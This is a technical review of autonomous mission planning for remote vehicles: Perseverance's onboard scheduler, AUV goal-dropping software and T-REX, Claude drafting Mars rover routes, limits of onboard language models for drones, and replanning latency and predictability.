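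Operators returned to the master sequence for planned reasons, including a software update and solar conjunction, when the Sun lies between Earth and Mars and disrupts radio contact. One conjunction period lasted from 8 November to 1 December 2023. The record therefore covers the planner's performance during the ordinary gaps between uploads, which last a day or a few days, but not during the weeks when operators were hardest to reach.

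Most of the faults were minor. Waldram counts 159 anomalies for the whole mission since October 2023, of which 25 were connected with the new way of working. Six of those 25 involved failed activities. Gaines attributes five anomalies in the first year to flaws in the planner's software. Two of them led to lost activities, one because an activity was left out of the schedule and the other because the rover rejected a plan file.

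The benefits are harder to measure. Gaines says that the planner added nearly 800 metres of driving in its first year, typically tens of metres per drive and at most 75. This is plausible, since the hour-long observation described above would free enough time to drive 26 metres. But the figure depends on an estimate of how far Perseverance would have driven with a master sequence.

In the early months, the rover discarded about 20 percent of the energy it saved because its battery was already near its upper limit. Optional activities help use this surplus. Operators mark them as desirable but not essential, and the planner adds them if enough time and energy remain. Waldram mentions that the rover filmed dust devils two hours earlier than planned, at a better time for seeing them.

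Chien reports an informal analysis of more than 300 Martian days, in which 96 percent of the optional activities succeeded, adding about 7.7 percent to the activities that operators had directly requested. The 96 percent partly reflects how cautiously operators chose the optional activities. If nearly all of them fit, operators could probably have offered more or made some of them mandatory. A success rate of 70 percent from a much longer list might mean more science. The 7.7 percent is therefore more useful, but it is not compared with the result of a carefully written master sequence, which might have included some of the same activities.

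Comparing the years before and after October 2023 would not settle the question, because too much else changed. Maimone and colleagues describe two months in spring 2024 when slopes and rocks ruled out autonomous driving, and a driving software update in August 2025. Between September 2024 and December 2025, 25 people left the team that operates the rover's wheels, arm and drill. The record drive of 411.7 metres on 19 June 2025 also had several causes. It started as soon as the motors were warm enough, which the planner is good at arranging, but the team also calculated how to keep the low Sun out of the cameras so that the rover could continue until late in the day.

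All these results come from JPL, and many come from the people who designed, tested or introduced the planner. That is no reason to doubt the counts of plans and activities, but the estimates of distance and energy saved involve more judgement. A fairer test would run the same Martian days with and without the onboard planner. Parjan and Gaines's team did something like this in simulation, using plans from a period of fast driving in 2022. An outside group could repeat it with the temperatures and durations that the rover has recorded since, although the results would still depend on the simulator.

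### Replanning a drone's meeting with its charger

A simulation can make the comparison that the rover's record lacks, by running the same kind of mission with and without replanning. Mondal, Russo and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable Aerial–Ground Vehicle Collaboration*, did this with an arrangement like PRO-SPECT's, in which a drone visits a list of places and recharges on a ground vehicle. The drone could fly for 100 seconds, and the software aimed to keep each flight within 90. When the drone fell behind schedule, the replanner went through four steps:

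1. It checked whether both vehicles could still reach the planned meeting point in time.
2. If not, it removed visits from the end of the drone's list, one at a time, until it found a meeting point that both could reach.
3. If that failed, it raised the limit from 90 to 95 seconds and tried again.
4. If nothing worked, the drone landed where it was, and the ground vehicle went to collect it.

The researchers used three scenarios with 10 places to visit and 8 possible meeting points. They added wind gusts and errors in the satellite positions, and made the drone fly 15 percent slower than the original plan assumed. Of the "risky" flights, those planned to last more than 80 seconds, 83.33 percent exceeded the 90-second limit without replanning, compared with 20 percent with replanning. The average difference between planned and actual duration fell from 14.3 to 1.43 percent.

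The improvement is large, but the test favoured replanning. A flight planned for 88 seconds would take about 104 at the lower speed, so a drone that kept to its original list was almost bound to overrun. The percentages could also come from very few flights, since 83.33 percent is five out of six and 20 percent is one out of five. A flight can also exceed 90 seconds without running out of battery, which happens at 100. The replanner's third step allows flights to exceed 90 seconds, so some of the remaining violations may have been planned.

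Both the simulation and the rover's record support the general conclusion that a vehicle wastes less of its margin when it can respond to how long activities actually take. Perseverance carries its planner on board, but the drone's replanner runs on a central computer that has to exchange messages with both vehicles. If the link fails, the drone loses its replanner along with its operator.

The two systems also drop work in different ways. Perseverance schedules activities by priority, so it usually drops the ones operators ranked lowest first. The drone's replanner cuts stops from the end of the route, even if the last stop is the one people most wanted to see.

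## Choosing which goals to keep or drop

Perseverance's planner leaves out activities that do not fit, but its operators can restore them in the new instructions they send every day or every few days. An AUV that spends months at sea may have to choose for itself which goals to keep. It often has more goals than its battery, memory and time allow, a problem called oversubscription. Operators have good reason to assign too many goals, because missions are expensive and an AUV that returns with unused charge could have collected more data.

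Under an approach called goal reasoning, the vehicle can form new goals as well as drop existing ones. Its software detects a discrepancy between expected and observed conditions, looks for an explanation, forms a goal in response, and ranks that goal against the existing ones. Suppose the survey AUV uses its battery faster than planned. A current would call for a shorter survey, but a piece of fishing net caught on the hull might call for a new goal, such as surfacing so that the crew can remove it. The software would have to rank that goal above the remaining tracks.

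### An AUV that edits its own list

*Online plan modification in uncertain resource-constrained environments* (Harris, Hawes and Dearden, 2021) presents software that adds and removes goals during long autonomous underwater vehicle (AUV) missions. Scientists choose the survey locations and give each dataset a value in advance. A dataset counts only if the AUV sends it by satellite or still has it on board at recovery. The AUV receives a lower reward if it ends the mission away from the agreed place, because the support ship then has to change its route.

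Before departure, the software makes a plan using the average energy and memory that each action needs. It places decision points after the actions whose resource use is most uncertain, since a reading taken then is the most informative. For each decision point, it also prepares a plan fragment for every goal, containing the actions needed to achieve that goal alone. This avoids storing a contingency branch for every combination of goals. At each decision point during the mission, the software goes through these steps:

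1. It estimates the chance of completing the rest of the plan with the battery and memory that remain.
2. If the chance is below 84.1 percent, it tries removing each goal in turn, along with any actions that served only that goal. It keeps the best plan that meets the threshold. If no plan does, it removes another goal, and in the extreme case it drops them all and ends the mission.
3. If there is enough charge to spare, it tries to fit in the fragments for other goals. It adds the goal that improves the plan most, provided that the chance of success stays above the threshold.
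4. It checks whether a later decision point would be a better place for the new goal, for instance because the route passes closer to it. Then it looks for further goals to add.

For the battery, the estimate is

$$P = \Phi\!\left(\frac{B-\mu}{\sigma}\right)$$

where *B* is the remaining charge, μ is the sum of the average energy needs of the remaining actions, σ² is the sum of their variances, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The threshold of 84.1 percent means that the AUV has one standard deviation more charge than it needs on average. To compare plans, the software multiplies their value by the square of the chance of success, which penalises risky plans more heavily than an ordinary expected value would.

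### Three goals and a shrinking battery

Suppose the survey AUV has finished mapping and has three goals left. In this invented example, energy is a percentage of a full battery.

| Task | Value | Average energy | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspect the wreck | 100 | 24 | 4 |
| Photograph the pipeline | 60 | 12 | 2 |
| Take water samples | 30 | 9 | 1 |
| Return to the ship | – | 25 | 2 |

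Doing everything takes 70 percent on average. The variances add up to 16 + 4 + 1 + 4 = 25, so the standard deviation is 5, and the AUV needs a charge of 75 percent to meet the threshold. The next table shows what it would do with less charge, ignoring memory.

| Charge left | Chance of completing all three | Goals kept | Value | Chance of completing these |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 98% | All three | 190 | 98% |
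| 72% | 66% | Wreck, pipeline | 160 | 99% |
| 65% | 16% | Wreck, samples | 130 | 94% |
| 50% | Almost 0 | Pipeline, samples | 90 | 91% |
| 38% | Almost 0 | Samples | 30 | 96% |

At 72 percent, the AUV drops the water samples, its least valuable goal. At 65 percent, it doesn't have quite enough charge for both the wreck and the pipeline, so it keeps the wreck and replaces the pipeline with the samples. At 50 percent, it doesn't have enough charge for the wreck, its most valuable goal. Software that kept deleting the least valuable goal until the rest fitted would do much worse at that charge, because it would delete the samples, then the pipeline, then the wreck, and the AUV would return without completing any goals.

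Harris and colleagues assume independence, as the designers of the drone planner PRO-SPECT do, but a current or marine growth on the hull affects the energy use of every action. Suppose the AUV has 65 percent of its energy left and a current raises all its energy use by half. The wreck takes 36 percent instead of 24, which leaves 29. The software then drops the samples and calculates a 98 percent chance of getting home, because its forecast for the trip is still 25 percent. The trip actually takes 37.5 percent, so the AUV runs out of power on the way. To avoid this, the software would have to revise its energy forecasts as well as its goals.

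### Results in simulation

The researchers tested their software on a simulated network of 20 survey locations with one dataset at each. Two test missions began with five goals and two with ten, and the software could add any of the others. Each mission ran 50 times at each of three resource levels. The lowest level gave the AUV the average energy needed for each action in its first plan, plus one standard deviation per action. The other two levels were 10 and 20 percent higher. The researchers also varied the number of decision points, from none (a fixed plan) to one after every action.

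At the lowest resource level, 83.5 percent of missions with a fixed plan succeeded, compared with 96.6 percent of missions that could change their goals. The adaptive missions earned 7.7 percent less when they succeeded, because they had dropped some goals. If a failed mission earned nothing, they would still earn about 7 percent more on average. At the higher levels, missions with a fixed plan already succeeded 96 or 97 percent of the time, but the adaptive missions earned 7.9 percent more by adding goals. Placing decision points after more than a fifth of the actions made no significant difference.

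These success rates are well above the 84.1 percent threshold, probably because the software can drop more goals later if the mission goes badly. The battery may also have mattered less than it seems. At the lowest level, the largest dataset had about a one-in-six chance of not fitting into memory, which could have caused many of the fixed plan's failures.

Harris and colleagues also tried a simpler rule, which considered changing goals whenever the AUV had used clearly more or less than forecast. Their method earned 10.5 percent more than this rule did. The simpler rule removed nearly as many goals as it added, and the researchers suspect it was restoring goals it had recently dropped. Using more than forecast is a poor reason to drop a goal if the AUV still has plenty of charge for the rest of its plan.

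The researchers also compared their software with OPTIC, an existing planner that searches much more thoroughly for the best set of optional goals. OPTIC could not solve the original missions, so they created five smaller problems, each with five compulsory and five optional goals. They also removed all uncertainty and prevented their own software from dropping goals. OPTIC's plans earned 3.26 percent more and used 2.59 percent less battery. Per unit of battery, the new software earned on average 93.2 percent as much as OPTIC. The new software found a plan every time, while OPTIC failed to find one within an hour in 10 percent of cases.

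This is good evidence that the quick method chooses additional goals sensibly. It was less successful at removing goals. In a separate test where it had to remove one, it found a plan in only 46.2 percent of cases, compared with 85.2 percent for a planner that started again from scratch. Starting again took about 18 seconds longer on average, a delay that would matter little to an AUV on a mission of several months. Another advantage of the prepared fragments is that people can review them before departure. Harris and colleagues did not test the software on a real vehicle.

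### T-REX and the water sampler

An AUV had formed some of its own goals at sea more than a decade earlier. *Adaptive Control for Autonomous Underwater Vehicles* (McGann, Py and colleagues, 2008) describes T-REX, the "Teleo-Reactive Executive", which controlled an AUV belonging to the Monterey Bay Aquarium Research Institute (MBARI) in California. The scientists wanted water from layers of suspended particles that drift out from the seabed. They could not predict exactly where the layers would be, so they could not tell the AUV in advance where to sample.

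T-REX divides the work among three control loops that differ in what they handle, how far ahead they plan and how quickly they must react.

| Control loop | What it handles | How far ahead it plans | Reaction time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mission Manager | Survey goals and their order | The whole mission, about 10 hours | Minutes if necessary |
| Navigator | The next movements and the water sampler | About 60 seconds | 1 second |
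| Vehicle control | Commands such as "descend" | It does not plan | Immediate |

A single planner that reconsidered the whole mission at every step could be too slow to catch a thin layer, since the AUV travels 90 metres a minute. With separate loops, the Navigator can respond to a sensor reading without waiting for the Mission Manager. The higher loop sends goals to the lower one and receives observations in return. All the loops update their picture of the vehicle every second, even if one is still planning. If an observation contradicts a loop's plan, the loop discards the plan and works from what the AUV has observed.

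To decide when to take a sample, the Navigator estimates the chance that the AUV is inside the layer. It uses a hidden Markov model, a method for inferring something it cannot observe directly from a series of imperfect readings. Here the hidden state *s* is either "inside" or "outside", and the readings come from two optical sensors. Each new reading $c_t$ updates the estimate:

$$p_t(s) = a_t\;p(c_t \mid s)\sum_{s'} p(s \mid s')\,p_{t-1}(s')$$

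The sum predicts the state from the previous estimate, $p(c_t \mid s)$ is the probability of getting this reading in state *s*, and $a_t$ scales the results so they add up to 1.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of being inside is 20 percent. An AUV that is inside has a 90 percent chance of still being there at the next reading, and one that is outside has a 5 percent chance of entering. The predicted chance of being inside is therefore 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.05 × 0.8 = 22 percent. The sensors then give a cloudy reading, which has a probability of 0.6 inside the layer and 0.1 outside. The estimate rises to

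$$\frac{0.6 \times 0.22}{0.6 \times 0.22 + 0.1 \times 0.78} \approx 0.63$$

A second cloudy reading raises it to 89 percent, so the AUV can react quickly without relying on a single odd measurement.

When "inside" dominates the estimate and the AUV is far enough from its earlier samples, T-REX creates a goal to take another sample. The planner then selects an empty container and triggers it. Harvey, Zhang and Ryan (2012) describe AUV samplers of this kind that take in 1.8 litres in less than two seconds, or within about 3 metres of travel at this AUV's speed. An AUV carrying them collects only ten samples per mission, but T-REX does not compare the present spot with a better one that might lie ahead, so it could use a container near the edge of a layer and have one fewer for the middle. T-REX also adjusts the distance between survey lines according to the chance that the last line crossed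 the layer.

McGann and colleagues report two surveys, one of a particle layer over Monterey Canyon and one of a plume of coastal water from Elkhorn Slough. In both, the AUV found its target, adjusted its line spacing and never triggered the sampler outside the target. Over four hours at the canyon, T-REX issued 188 commands, which an operator would otherwise have had to write beforehand without knowing where the layer was. Planning took less than 1 percent of the processor's time on average. The surveys show that a modest computer can create useful goals at sea, but without a scripted survey of the same layer for comparison, it is unclear how much better the samples were.

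### Later trials at sea

In March 2015, engineers from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, working with other groups, tested mission-planning software on an underwater glider off the western coast of Australia. Coley explains in *A New Age for Underwater Autonomy* that scientists gave the glider their goals directly, and its software chose which places to explore and in what order. The software revised the plan at each satellite contact and could drop a task it had been unable to complete. When another vehicle took longer than expected in one area, the glider changed its priorities and stayed where it was to avoid a collision.

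After a week, the team found that the glider could work in areas that had required more expensive AUVs. This account comes largely from Brian Williams, the system's principal developer, and includes no figures on how many goals the glider dropped or how good its choices were.

A more recent trial left most of the choice to people. *Deployment and Development of a Cognitive Teleoreactive Framework for Deep Sea Autonomy* (Thierauf, 2025) describes a March 2025 dive by the deep-sea AUV Sentry. Sentry's older software cannot detect that the vehicle is ahead of schedule and use a spare hour to investigate a hydrothermal plume, a cloud of hot, mineral-rich water from the seabed. Given only the desired results, including a completed survey and a return to the surface, the new software, DINOS-R, correctly planned a descent, a calibration, the survey lines and an ascent. The operators replaced its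 survey lines with those from an earlier dive for safety, and also removed the calibration.

Half an hour before the survey was due to end, the team on the ship sent Sentry a new goal by sound: to be ready for recovery. The software worked out the steps, and Sentry surfaced safely. The dive showed that an AUV can plan for a new goal under water, but the goal came from the ship. Thierauf also mentions that nobody maintains T-REX any more, because it required a specialised language that few operators knew.

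MBARI has continued to work on vehicles that adjust their paths to what they detect. Somers describes three trials in Monterey Bay in which an AUV used an image detector to search for *Nanomia septata*, a relative of jellyfish. When the detector found more of them at a certain depth, the software adjusted the depth limits to keep the AUV there. The software changed where the AUV searched but not its goal.

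### What the values leave out

People have to decide what each goal is worth before they know what the vehicle will encounter. Williams told Coley that a vehicle's plans can only be as good as the model people give it. Different values could lead the AUV to different goals, as in the branching plan for the wreck and the pipeline.

The values also measure each goal's worth only relative to the others. If the scientists divided all three by 100, every plan's score would shrink by the same factor, so the AUV would make the same choices and take the same risks for work that was hardly worth doing. The calculation treats every goal on the list as worth something and doesn't test whether that is still true.

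Suppose another ship surveys the wreck while the AUV is out of contact. The AUV's inspection is now pointless, but the AUV cannot detect this because the wreck looks the same and the battery readings are normal. A better onboard planner would not help, since only people on the surface know about the other survey.

A mission can also become harmful in a way the vehicle could have detected. If a piece of net catches on the AUV's hull, its software might detect the extra energy use and attribute it to a current. The AUV would then drop a few low-value tracks and drag the net across a reef while following the rest, earning points for each track it completed. An operator who saw a photograph of the hull would probably stop the survey immediately.

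Designers can deal with some of these cases in advance. They can make a goal expire after a certain time, as in the Azores trial, where the planner rejected a survey based on an old whale sighting. They can also give a harmful result a large negative value, but a penalty for dragging a net works only if the software can recognise a net. To guard against events that nobody foresaw, they can limit how long the vehicle may work without contact. This eventually stops a pointless mission, but it also cuts short missions that are still worthwhile.

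## General-purpose AI models as planners

A conventional planner works with the states, branches and goal values that people encoded before departure, so it can respond to a net on the AUV's hull only if someone included nets. General-purpose AI models might handle some of the situations that people left out. A language model, trained on vast amounts of text, can follow instructions on almost any subject, and a vision-language model can also interpret images. Given a photograph of the hull and an instruction to map the seabed without damaging it, a vision-language model might recognise the net and recommend stopping, even though nobody had defined a state for dragging a net.

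Researchers have tried using general-purpose models for several parts of the operator's job. *OWLS* (Ku, Tevere and colleagues, 2026) gives a vision-language model a description of ground that a rover can cross. The model scores every pixel of a camera image against the description, and a conventional planner uses the scores to estimate how fast the rover can go in each place. Engineers don't have to list the types of terrain or label examples of them. In *WayFinder* (2026), a robot that gets stuck queries a model for a safe waypoint that the robot has not yet tried. The model receives a map of the area and the robot's past path. After the model replies, the robot's own fast control software does the driving.

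*A Simulation Platform for AUV Fault Recovery* (2026) uses a language model for diagnosis, probably the step where an absent operator is missed most. When the AUV detects an anomaly, its software sends the model the mission state, recent sensor readings, motor condition and available recovery actions. The model returns a diagnosis and a recovery plan, and other software checks the plan's format before the AUV carries it out. This check could catch a missing depth setting but not a wrong diagnosis.

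### How Claude planned two drives on Mars

The best-known use of such a model for a distant vehicle took place on Earth. JPL had Claude, which the company Anthropic makes, draft the waypoints for Perseverance's drives on 8 and 10 December 2025. Accounts by NASA JPL and in Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* describe the process:

1. Engineers gathered data and experience from years of driving the rover and gave them to Claude as background.
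2. Claude analysed images from a camera orbiting Mars, along with data on the slope of the ground. It identified features such as bedrock, boulder fields and sand ripples.
3. It joined ten-metre segments into a route, criticised its own draft and revised the waypoints. It wrote the commands in Rover Markup Language, which engineers had developed for earlier Mars rovers.
4. Engineers ran the commands through a simulated copy of the rover and checked more than 500,000 variables, including its predicted positions.
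5. The rover's human drivers reviewed the route and made minor changes.
6. JPL sent the commands to Mars. Perseverance drove 210 metres on the first day and 246 on the second.

NASA JPL writes that the AI created the route "without the input of human route planners", but Anthropic mentions one place where the drivers improved it. The route passed through a narrow corridor with sand ripples on both sides. Ground-level images, which Claude had not received, showed the ripples more clearly than the orbital images did, so the drivers split that part of the route into shorter segments. The change was small, but sand can end a mission, as it did for the rover Spirit, which got stuck in 2009 and never got out.

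The engineers estimate that using Claude this way will halve route-planning time. That seems plausible, since reviewing a draft is usually quicker than making one, but the estimate is based on two drives. Neither account compares Claude's routes with ones that people drew for the same ground.

The drives show that a general-purpose model can do skilled planning work when people supply the data and check the result. They did not test whether it can replace an operator who is out of reach, because Claude did its work before the commands left Earth, while JPL had its normal contact with the rover. Perseverance's own processor is far too slow to run such a model.

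### The most capable models need a link

Drones can carry much faster computers than a Mars rover, but they face a similar problem. If a drone gets its plans from a large model in a data centre, jamming the link cuts off the planner as well as the operator. A model on board avoids this, but it has to be smaller and is usually weaker. *General-Purpose AI and the Future of Drone Autonomy in Contested Environments*, a 2026 study from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, calls this trade-off unavoidable.

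The study concludes that small, specialised models respond quickly but cannot handle many of the complex decisions that arise in combat. Large general-purpose models can consider more context, but they are too slow for many flying tasks and have not been shown to work reliably in varied conditions. GovAI expects armed forces to combine the two approaches. The most sophisticated autonomy would first run on computers outside the drone and on a few large, expensive aircraft that can carry powerful chips, while cheap, mass-produced drones would have less sophisticated autonomy.

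An AUV has even less choice, because its acoustic link is so slow that consulting a planner in a data centre would be about as hard as consulting a human expert.

A test with a real drone supports GovAI's point about reliability. In Anthropic's *Project Pilot*, the company Andon Labs asked 15 AI models to write software that would let a drone find a particular person in an office and follow them. Andon divided the job into five parts: building a 3D map from video, working out the drone's position, flying between rooms, detecting the person and following them. The baseline for each part was software that Andon's staff had written with the help of AI coding tools.

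The best model, Claude Fable 5, reached that standard in at least one of ten simulated runs on every part except the map, but its average run did so on only three of the five parts. On the real drone, it was better than the standard software at detecting and following the person. But it could not get from room to room, because errors in its map made it mistake a wall for a doorway and fly the drone into the wall. The drone flew slowly, in a single office, so a battlefield or a forest would probably be harder.

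This test also suggests a way around the dilemma, because the models were writing software. A large model could write or improve a vehicle's programs while the link works, and the vehicle could then run them without the model. The programs would still handle only the situations they were written for.

### What a small vehicle can carry

Power is one limit on an onboard model. *Cloud to Edge* (2026) reports that small computer boards draw 5 to 25 watts, a single data-centre processor draws 300 to 380 watts or more, and drone batteries store 90 to 260 watt-hours per kilogram. Running a 25-watt board for an hour therefore takes about 100 to 280 grams of battery. A 380-watt processor would take 1.5 to 4.2 kg, more than many small drones weigh.

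Memory also limits the size of the model that can run on board. A model's size is its number of parameters, the numerical values it learned in training. Engineers can compress each parameter to about half a byte with a modest loss of quality. In *Decision models for UAVBench and the viability of edge deployment*, Michelson, Muric and colleagues (2026) used a robotics board with about 5.25 gibibytes of usable memory, enough for roughly 11 billion compressed parameters if it held nothing else. Qwen3-235B, a large model they used for comparison, has 235 billion parameters and would need about 21 times as much memory.

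One study used UAVBench, a test of decisions for drones, to measure how much worse a drone's decisions are when it uses a small model. The test has 2,000 multiple-choice questions with seven possible answers each. In one, a drone is searching for missing people near an airport, in a strong crosswind, with poor satellite positioning and 30 percent of its battery in reserve. The right answer is to descend to 60 metres and adjust the spacing of its search pattern. Two of the wrong answers break the height limits, and another sends the drone home too soon.

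Qwen3-235B has the highest published score on this test, 83.55 percent. H2O Lightning 4B, the best of the small models that Michelson and colleagues tested, comes surprisingly close with 77.65 percent, although it is nearly 60 times smaller. It gives each listed answer a probability instead of writing text. Always answering "C" would score 25.3 percent.

The test makes the task easier, though, because it supplies the options and one of them is always right. A general-purpose model is most useful to a vehicle when no suitable option is on the list. H2O Lightning's score also came from a desktop Mac. The researchers tried to move four models of this type to the robotics board, but three never answered a question on it. The obstacles included operations that the board's software did not support and numerical errors introduced in conversion. H2O Lightning did run, but its probabilities failed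 a check against the original model's, so the researchers gave it only 100 questions.

The two ordinary language models tested on both machines kept the same ranking, but some of their individual answers changed, even though the model files were identical. Engineers therefore need to test a model on the computer that will fly. The board was also slow, taking roughly 4 to 17 seconds per question. A fixed-wing drone flying at 20 metres per second would cover 80 to 340 metres in that time.

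Steckler (2026), in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, reaches similar conclusions about military drones. The best object detectors for onboard computers perform roughly 30 percent worse than the laboratory versions, and models that reason step by step are far too slow for battlefield use. Steckler works at GovAI, so this is not independent support for GovAI's study.

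### When today's best models might fit

GovAI forecasts that models as capable as today's frontier models won't fit on board most drones for at least one to three years. The forecast assumes that onboard hardware limits stay the same and that developers keep reducing the model size needed for a given level of performance at the recent rate.

*Small models, big threats* (2026) provides some evidence for the second assumption. It used a public ranking based on six tests of language models, covering skills such as mathematics, science and following instructions. For several scores, it plotted how the model size needed to reach each score changed over time, and fitted an exponential decline. But the curves stop at a score of 50 percent, close to the highest on that ranking. The tests also consist of written questions, so the results are weak evidence of whether flying skills can be fitted into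 small models equally well.

The forecast depends heavily on how quickly the model size needed for a given capability shrinks. For a model as good as Qwen3-235B to fit on the robotics board, that size would have to shrink by a factor of 21, or about 4.4 halvings. This would take one to three years if it halved every three to eight months. On a board with four times the memory, halving every 5 to 15 months would be enough to fit the model in the same time. Today's frontier models are more capable than Qwen3-235B, which dates from 2025, so matching them may take longer.

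GovAI points out that its forecast covers only whether a drone could carry such a model. The model would also have to fly the drone well and respond fast enough, and the drone's builders would need a copy of it. The leading American companies keep their models' parameters private and may refuse to install them in combat zones, where an enemy could steal them. The best models that anyone can download come from China.

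### Why slow replanning matters

A vehicle that replans with a language model usually sends it a growing record of the mission: the task, recent actions, failures, and messages from other robots. The model processes this text in short pieces called tokens, so a longer record takes longer to process. Liu, You and colleagues measured this delay in a simulated navigation task in *When Replanning Becomes the Bottleneck* (2026). They also tested a method that deletes less important tokens but always keeps the beginning and end of the record.

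| Number of robots | Tokens per request | Time per request | Tokens after pruning | Time after pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,847 | 2.3 seconds | 823 | 1.1 seconds |
| 4 | 12,847 | 9.9 seconds | 3,421 | 4.2 seconds |
| 8 | 38,924 | 29.7 seconds | 9,234 | 11.2 seconds |

Pruning lowered the success rate by only one percentage point in each case. Deleting tokens at random saved as much time but lowered the success rate by 7 to 19 points.

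Success rates can also hide the delay. In a second navigation test, the robot finished every task even though 85.5 percent of its new plans missed a 2.5-second deadline. Every task also succeeded with eight vehicles at a simulated junction, although every plan was late and one in 20 took more than 8.5 seconds. Late plans evidently did little harm in these simulations, but they would do more in real traffic.

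The researchers' system, BRACE, also limits how often the robot asks for a new plan. It normally allows a request at step *t* only if

$$\tau_t \;\wedge\; (\Delta_t \ge \delta) \;\wedge\; (\kappa_t \ge \omega)$$

where $\tau_t$ means that something has triggered replanning, $\Delta_t$ is the number of steps since the last request, and $\kappa_t$ is the number since the plan last changed. The minimums δ and ω stop the robot from asking again at once or discarding a plan it has barely tried. After repeated failures, BRACE can relax these rules. With the limits and the pruning together, only 4.7 percent of plans were late in both the second navigation test and the junction test.

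A real robot arm was much slower. It succeeded in 8 percent of attempts to pick up fruit when it followed a single plan made at the start. Replanning without BRACE raised this to 24 percent, but one request in 20 took more than 29 seconds. With BRACE, the arm succeeded in 40 percent of attempts, and one request in 20 took more than about 23 seconds. In a task that involved pushing an object, BRACE reduced this time from about 35 seconds to 26. Replanning clearly helped the arm, but the plans still came far too slowly for a drone to avoid a tree.

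The simulations ran on a server whose graphics cards each have 48 gigabytes of memory, about nine times what the robotics board has. The same model might therefore not fit in a small vehicle's memory, and would run more slowly if it did.

How much this matters depends on the vehicle. In 30 seconds, the survey AUV travels 45 metres and a drone flying at 20 metres per second travels 600, while a parked rover does not move. If the AUV loses 2 points per minute of delay, as in the earlier example of waiting for the ship, it would lose one point during a 30-second request, compared with 20 for surfacing to ask a person. An AUV could therefore reasonably use a slow model to reconsider its mission if faster software kept it clear of obstacles in the meantime.

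### Trials on vehicles

Tests on board real vehicles have mostly dealt with recognising things. *In a First For Science, A Satellite Has Identified What It's Seeing* (Nield, 2026) reports that a satellite identified what it was looking at, which people and software on Earth normally do after the satellite has sent down large batches of pictures. *Resuming Vision-Language Inference across Onboard Interruptions* (2026) addresses interruptions to vision-language models running in orbit. The model encodes the image, builds up a store of intermediate results, then writes its answer one token at a time. If the satellite has to switch off its payload computer partway through, the model must start again unless other software has saved those results.

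Ku and colleagues tested their terrain method on a real rover, indoors and off-road, and on simulated Mars and Moon rovers across 200 computer-generated landscapes. The AUV recovery planner has so far run in a simulator. Its designers intend to put a small model on board because the AUV might not be able to reach a larger one.

No one appears to have cut the link to a moving vehicle in any of these trials and left a general-purpose model to replan its mission. The robot arm was in a laboratory, and Michelson and colleagues' board was not on a drone. The case for using such a model in place of an unreachable operator therefore rests on tests of separate skills.

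Language models have also made basic errors in simulated underwater missions. In *A Cognitive Architecture for Shared Autonomy in AUV Operations* (2026), three models had to judge whether a vehicle could carry out a mission that required a robotic arm. Each could wrongly conclude that the mission was fully possible when the vehicle had no arm. Buchholz and Carlucho (2026), in *World-Model-Grounded LLM Planning for AUV and ASV Navigation Near Offshore Wind Farms*, point out that a language model cannot judge how long a command should run or whether the vehicle will drift into an obstacle. In their system, the language model chooses the action, and a separate model of the vehicle's physics determines how long it lasts.

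Celi, Zacchini and Ferri (2026), in *A Layered View of LLM Support in Underwater Robotics*, would divide the work similarly. They work at NATO's maritime research centre, and in their experience, much of the effort in sea trials goes into diagnosing faults, interpreting data and adjusting missions. They would use language models to help with these tasks and replanning within set constraints, but leave control, perception and the execution of validated missions to conventional software. If the model proposed a task that required an arm the vehicle didn't have, a simple check against the equipment list could reject the plan before the vehicle set off.

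## Keeping an adaptive vehicle predictable

A vehicle that revises its own mission can make a good decision and still cause trouble, because people may be relying on the old plan. When the survey AUV shortened its survey to save its battery, it surfaced beside a crew who thought it was still about 10 km away. Software that can propose almost any new plan makes such surprises more likely. Designers have several ways to let a vehicle adapt while people can still foresee what matters to them.

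### Who has to foresee what

The operator mainly needs to know where the vehicle is, and when and where it will come back. People nearby need to know where it will turn in the next few minutes. In the FAA's simulations, for example, air traffic controllers could work around a lost-link aircraft if they learned its route early enough. Before the vehicle leaves, testers have to establish whether any combination of events could take it outside safe bounds.

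A vehicle can be unpredictable in one of these respects and predictable in another. Suppose the support ship has heard nothing from the survey AUV for two hours. At 1.5 metres per second, the AUV could have travelled 10.8 km in any direction, so a crew who know only its last position must consider a circle of 366 square kilometres. If a preset limit keeps the AUV within its survey area, which is about 2 km square, they must consider only about 4 square kilometres, however often it has rearranged its tracks. Knowing this limit is enough for a captain who only wants to avoid a collision, even though the crew can't foresee the AUV's route.

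People can also predict what a vehicle will do without understanding why. In *The Black Box, Unlocked*, a study of military AI for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, Holland Michel (2020) argues that a system should do what people expect, for reasons they can understand. A timer that sends an AUV home after an hour of silence meets both requirements. An AUV that never leaves its area but picks its tracks for reasons nobody can reconstruct is predictable in its position but hard to understand.

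### Why AUV operators held back

In *The Role of adaptive mission planning and control*, Brito, Bose and colleagues (2012) wrote that adaptive planning for AUVs was still at an early stage, although specialists had recognised its potential for years. They attributed the slow progress to the complexity of the mathematics and, perhaps more importantly, to a growing demand for numerical estimates of risk.

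In an online survey that began in October 2012, the group put the question to 25 AUV experts, who had 237 years of experience between them and worked for research laboratories, private companies and government institutions. Each expert divided 100 percent of their confidence among five explanations: people don't understand the technology, they are unsure how the vehicle will behave, the technology is too expensive, its benefits are too small, or its legal position is unclear. Fourteen of the 25 thought uncertainty about the vehicle's behaviour was the most likely barrier, and it received 37 percent of the confidence on average, with a median of 40 percent.

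The researchers then broke three of the explanations down, which gave ten root causes. The table shows the average confidence, in percent, in the leading ones. The last row combines two causes, missing documentation of risk and missing estimates of its probability.

| Root cause | All 25 | Managers | Technologists | Engineers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too few demonstration trials | 23.69 | 23.8 | 21.1 | 42.3 | 19.5 |
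| Benefits not significant | 18.07 | 16.0 | 26.7 | 16.3 | 5.0 |
| Technology too complex | 12.35 | 6.9 | 11.3 | 11.9 | 28.9 |
| Lack of risk assessment | 13.56 | 20.3 | 11.4 | 9.0 | 16.5 |

The 37 percent for uncertainty about behaviour combines two root causes, too few trials and lack of risk assessment. The ranking of root causes depends partly on how the researchers divided the broader causes. They left "benefits not significant" whole, at 18 percent, but split "failure to understand the technology", at about 23 percent, into three parts that each look minor.

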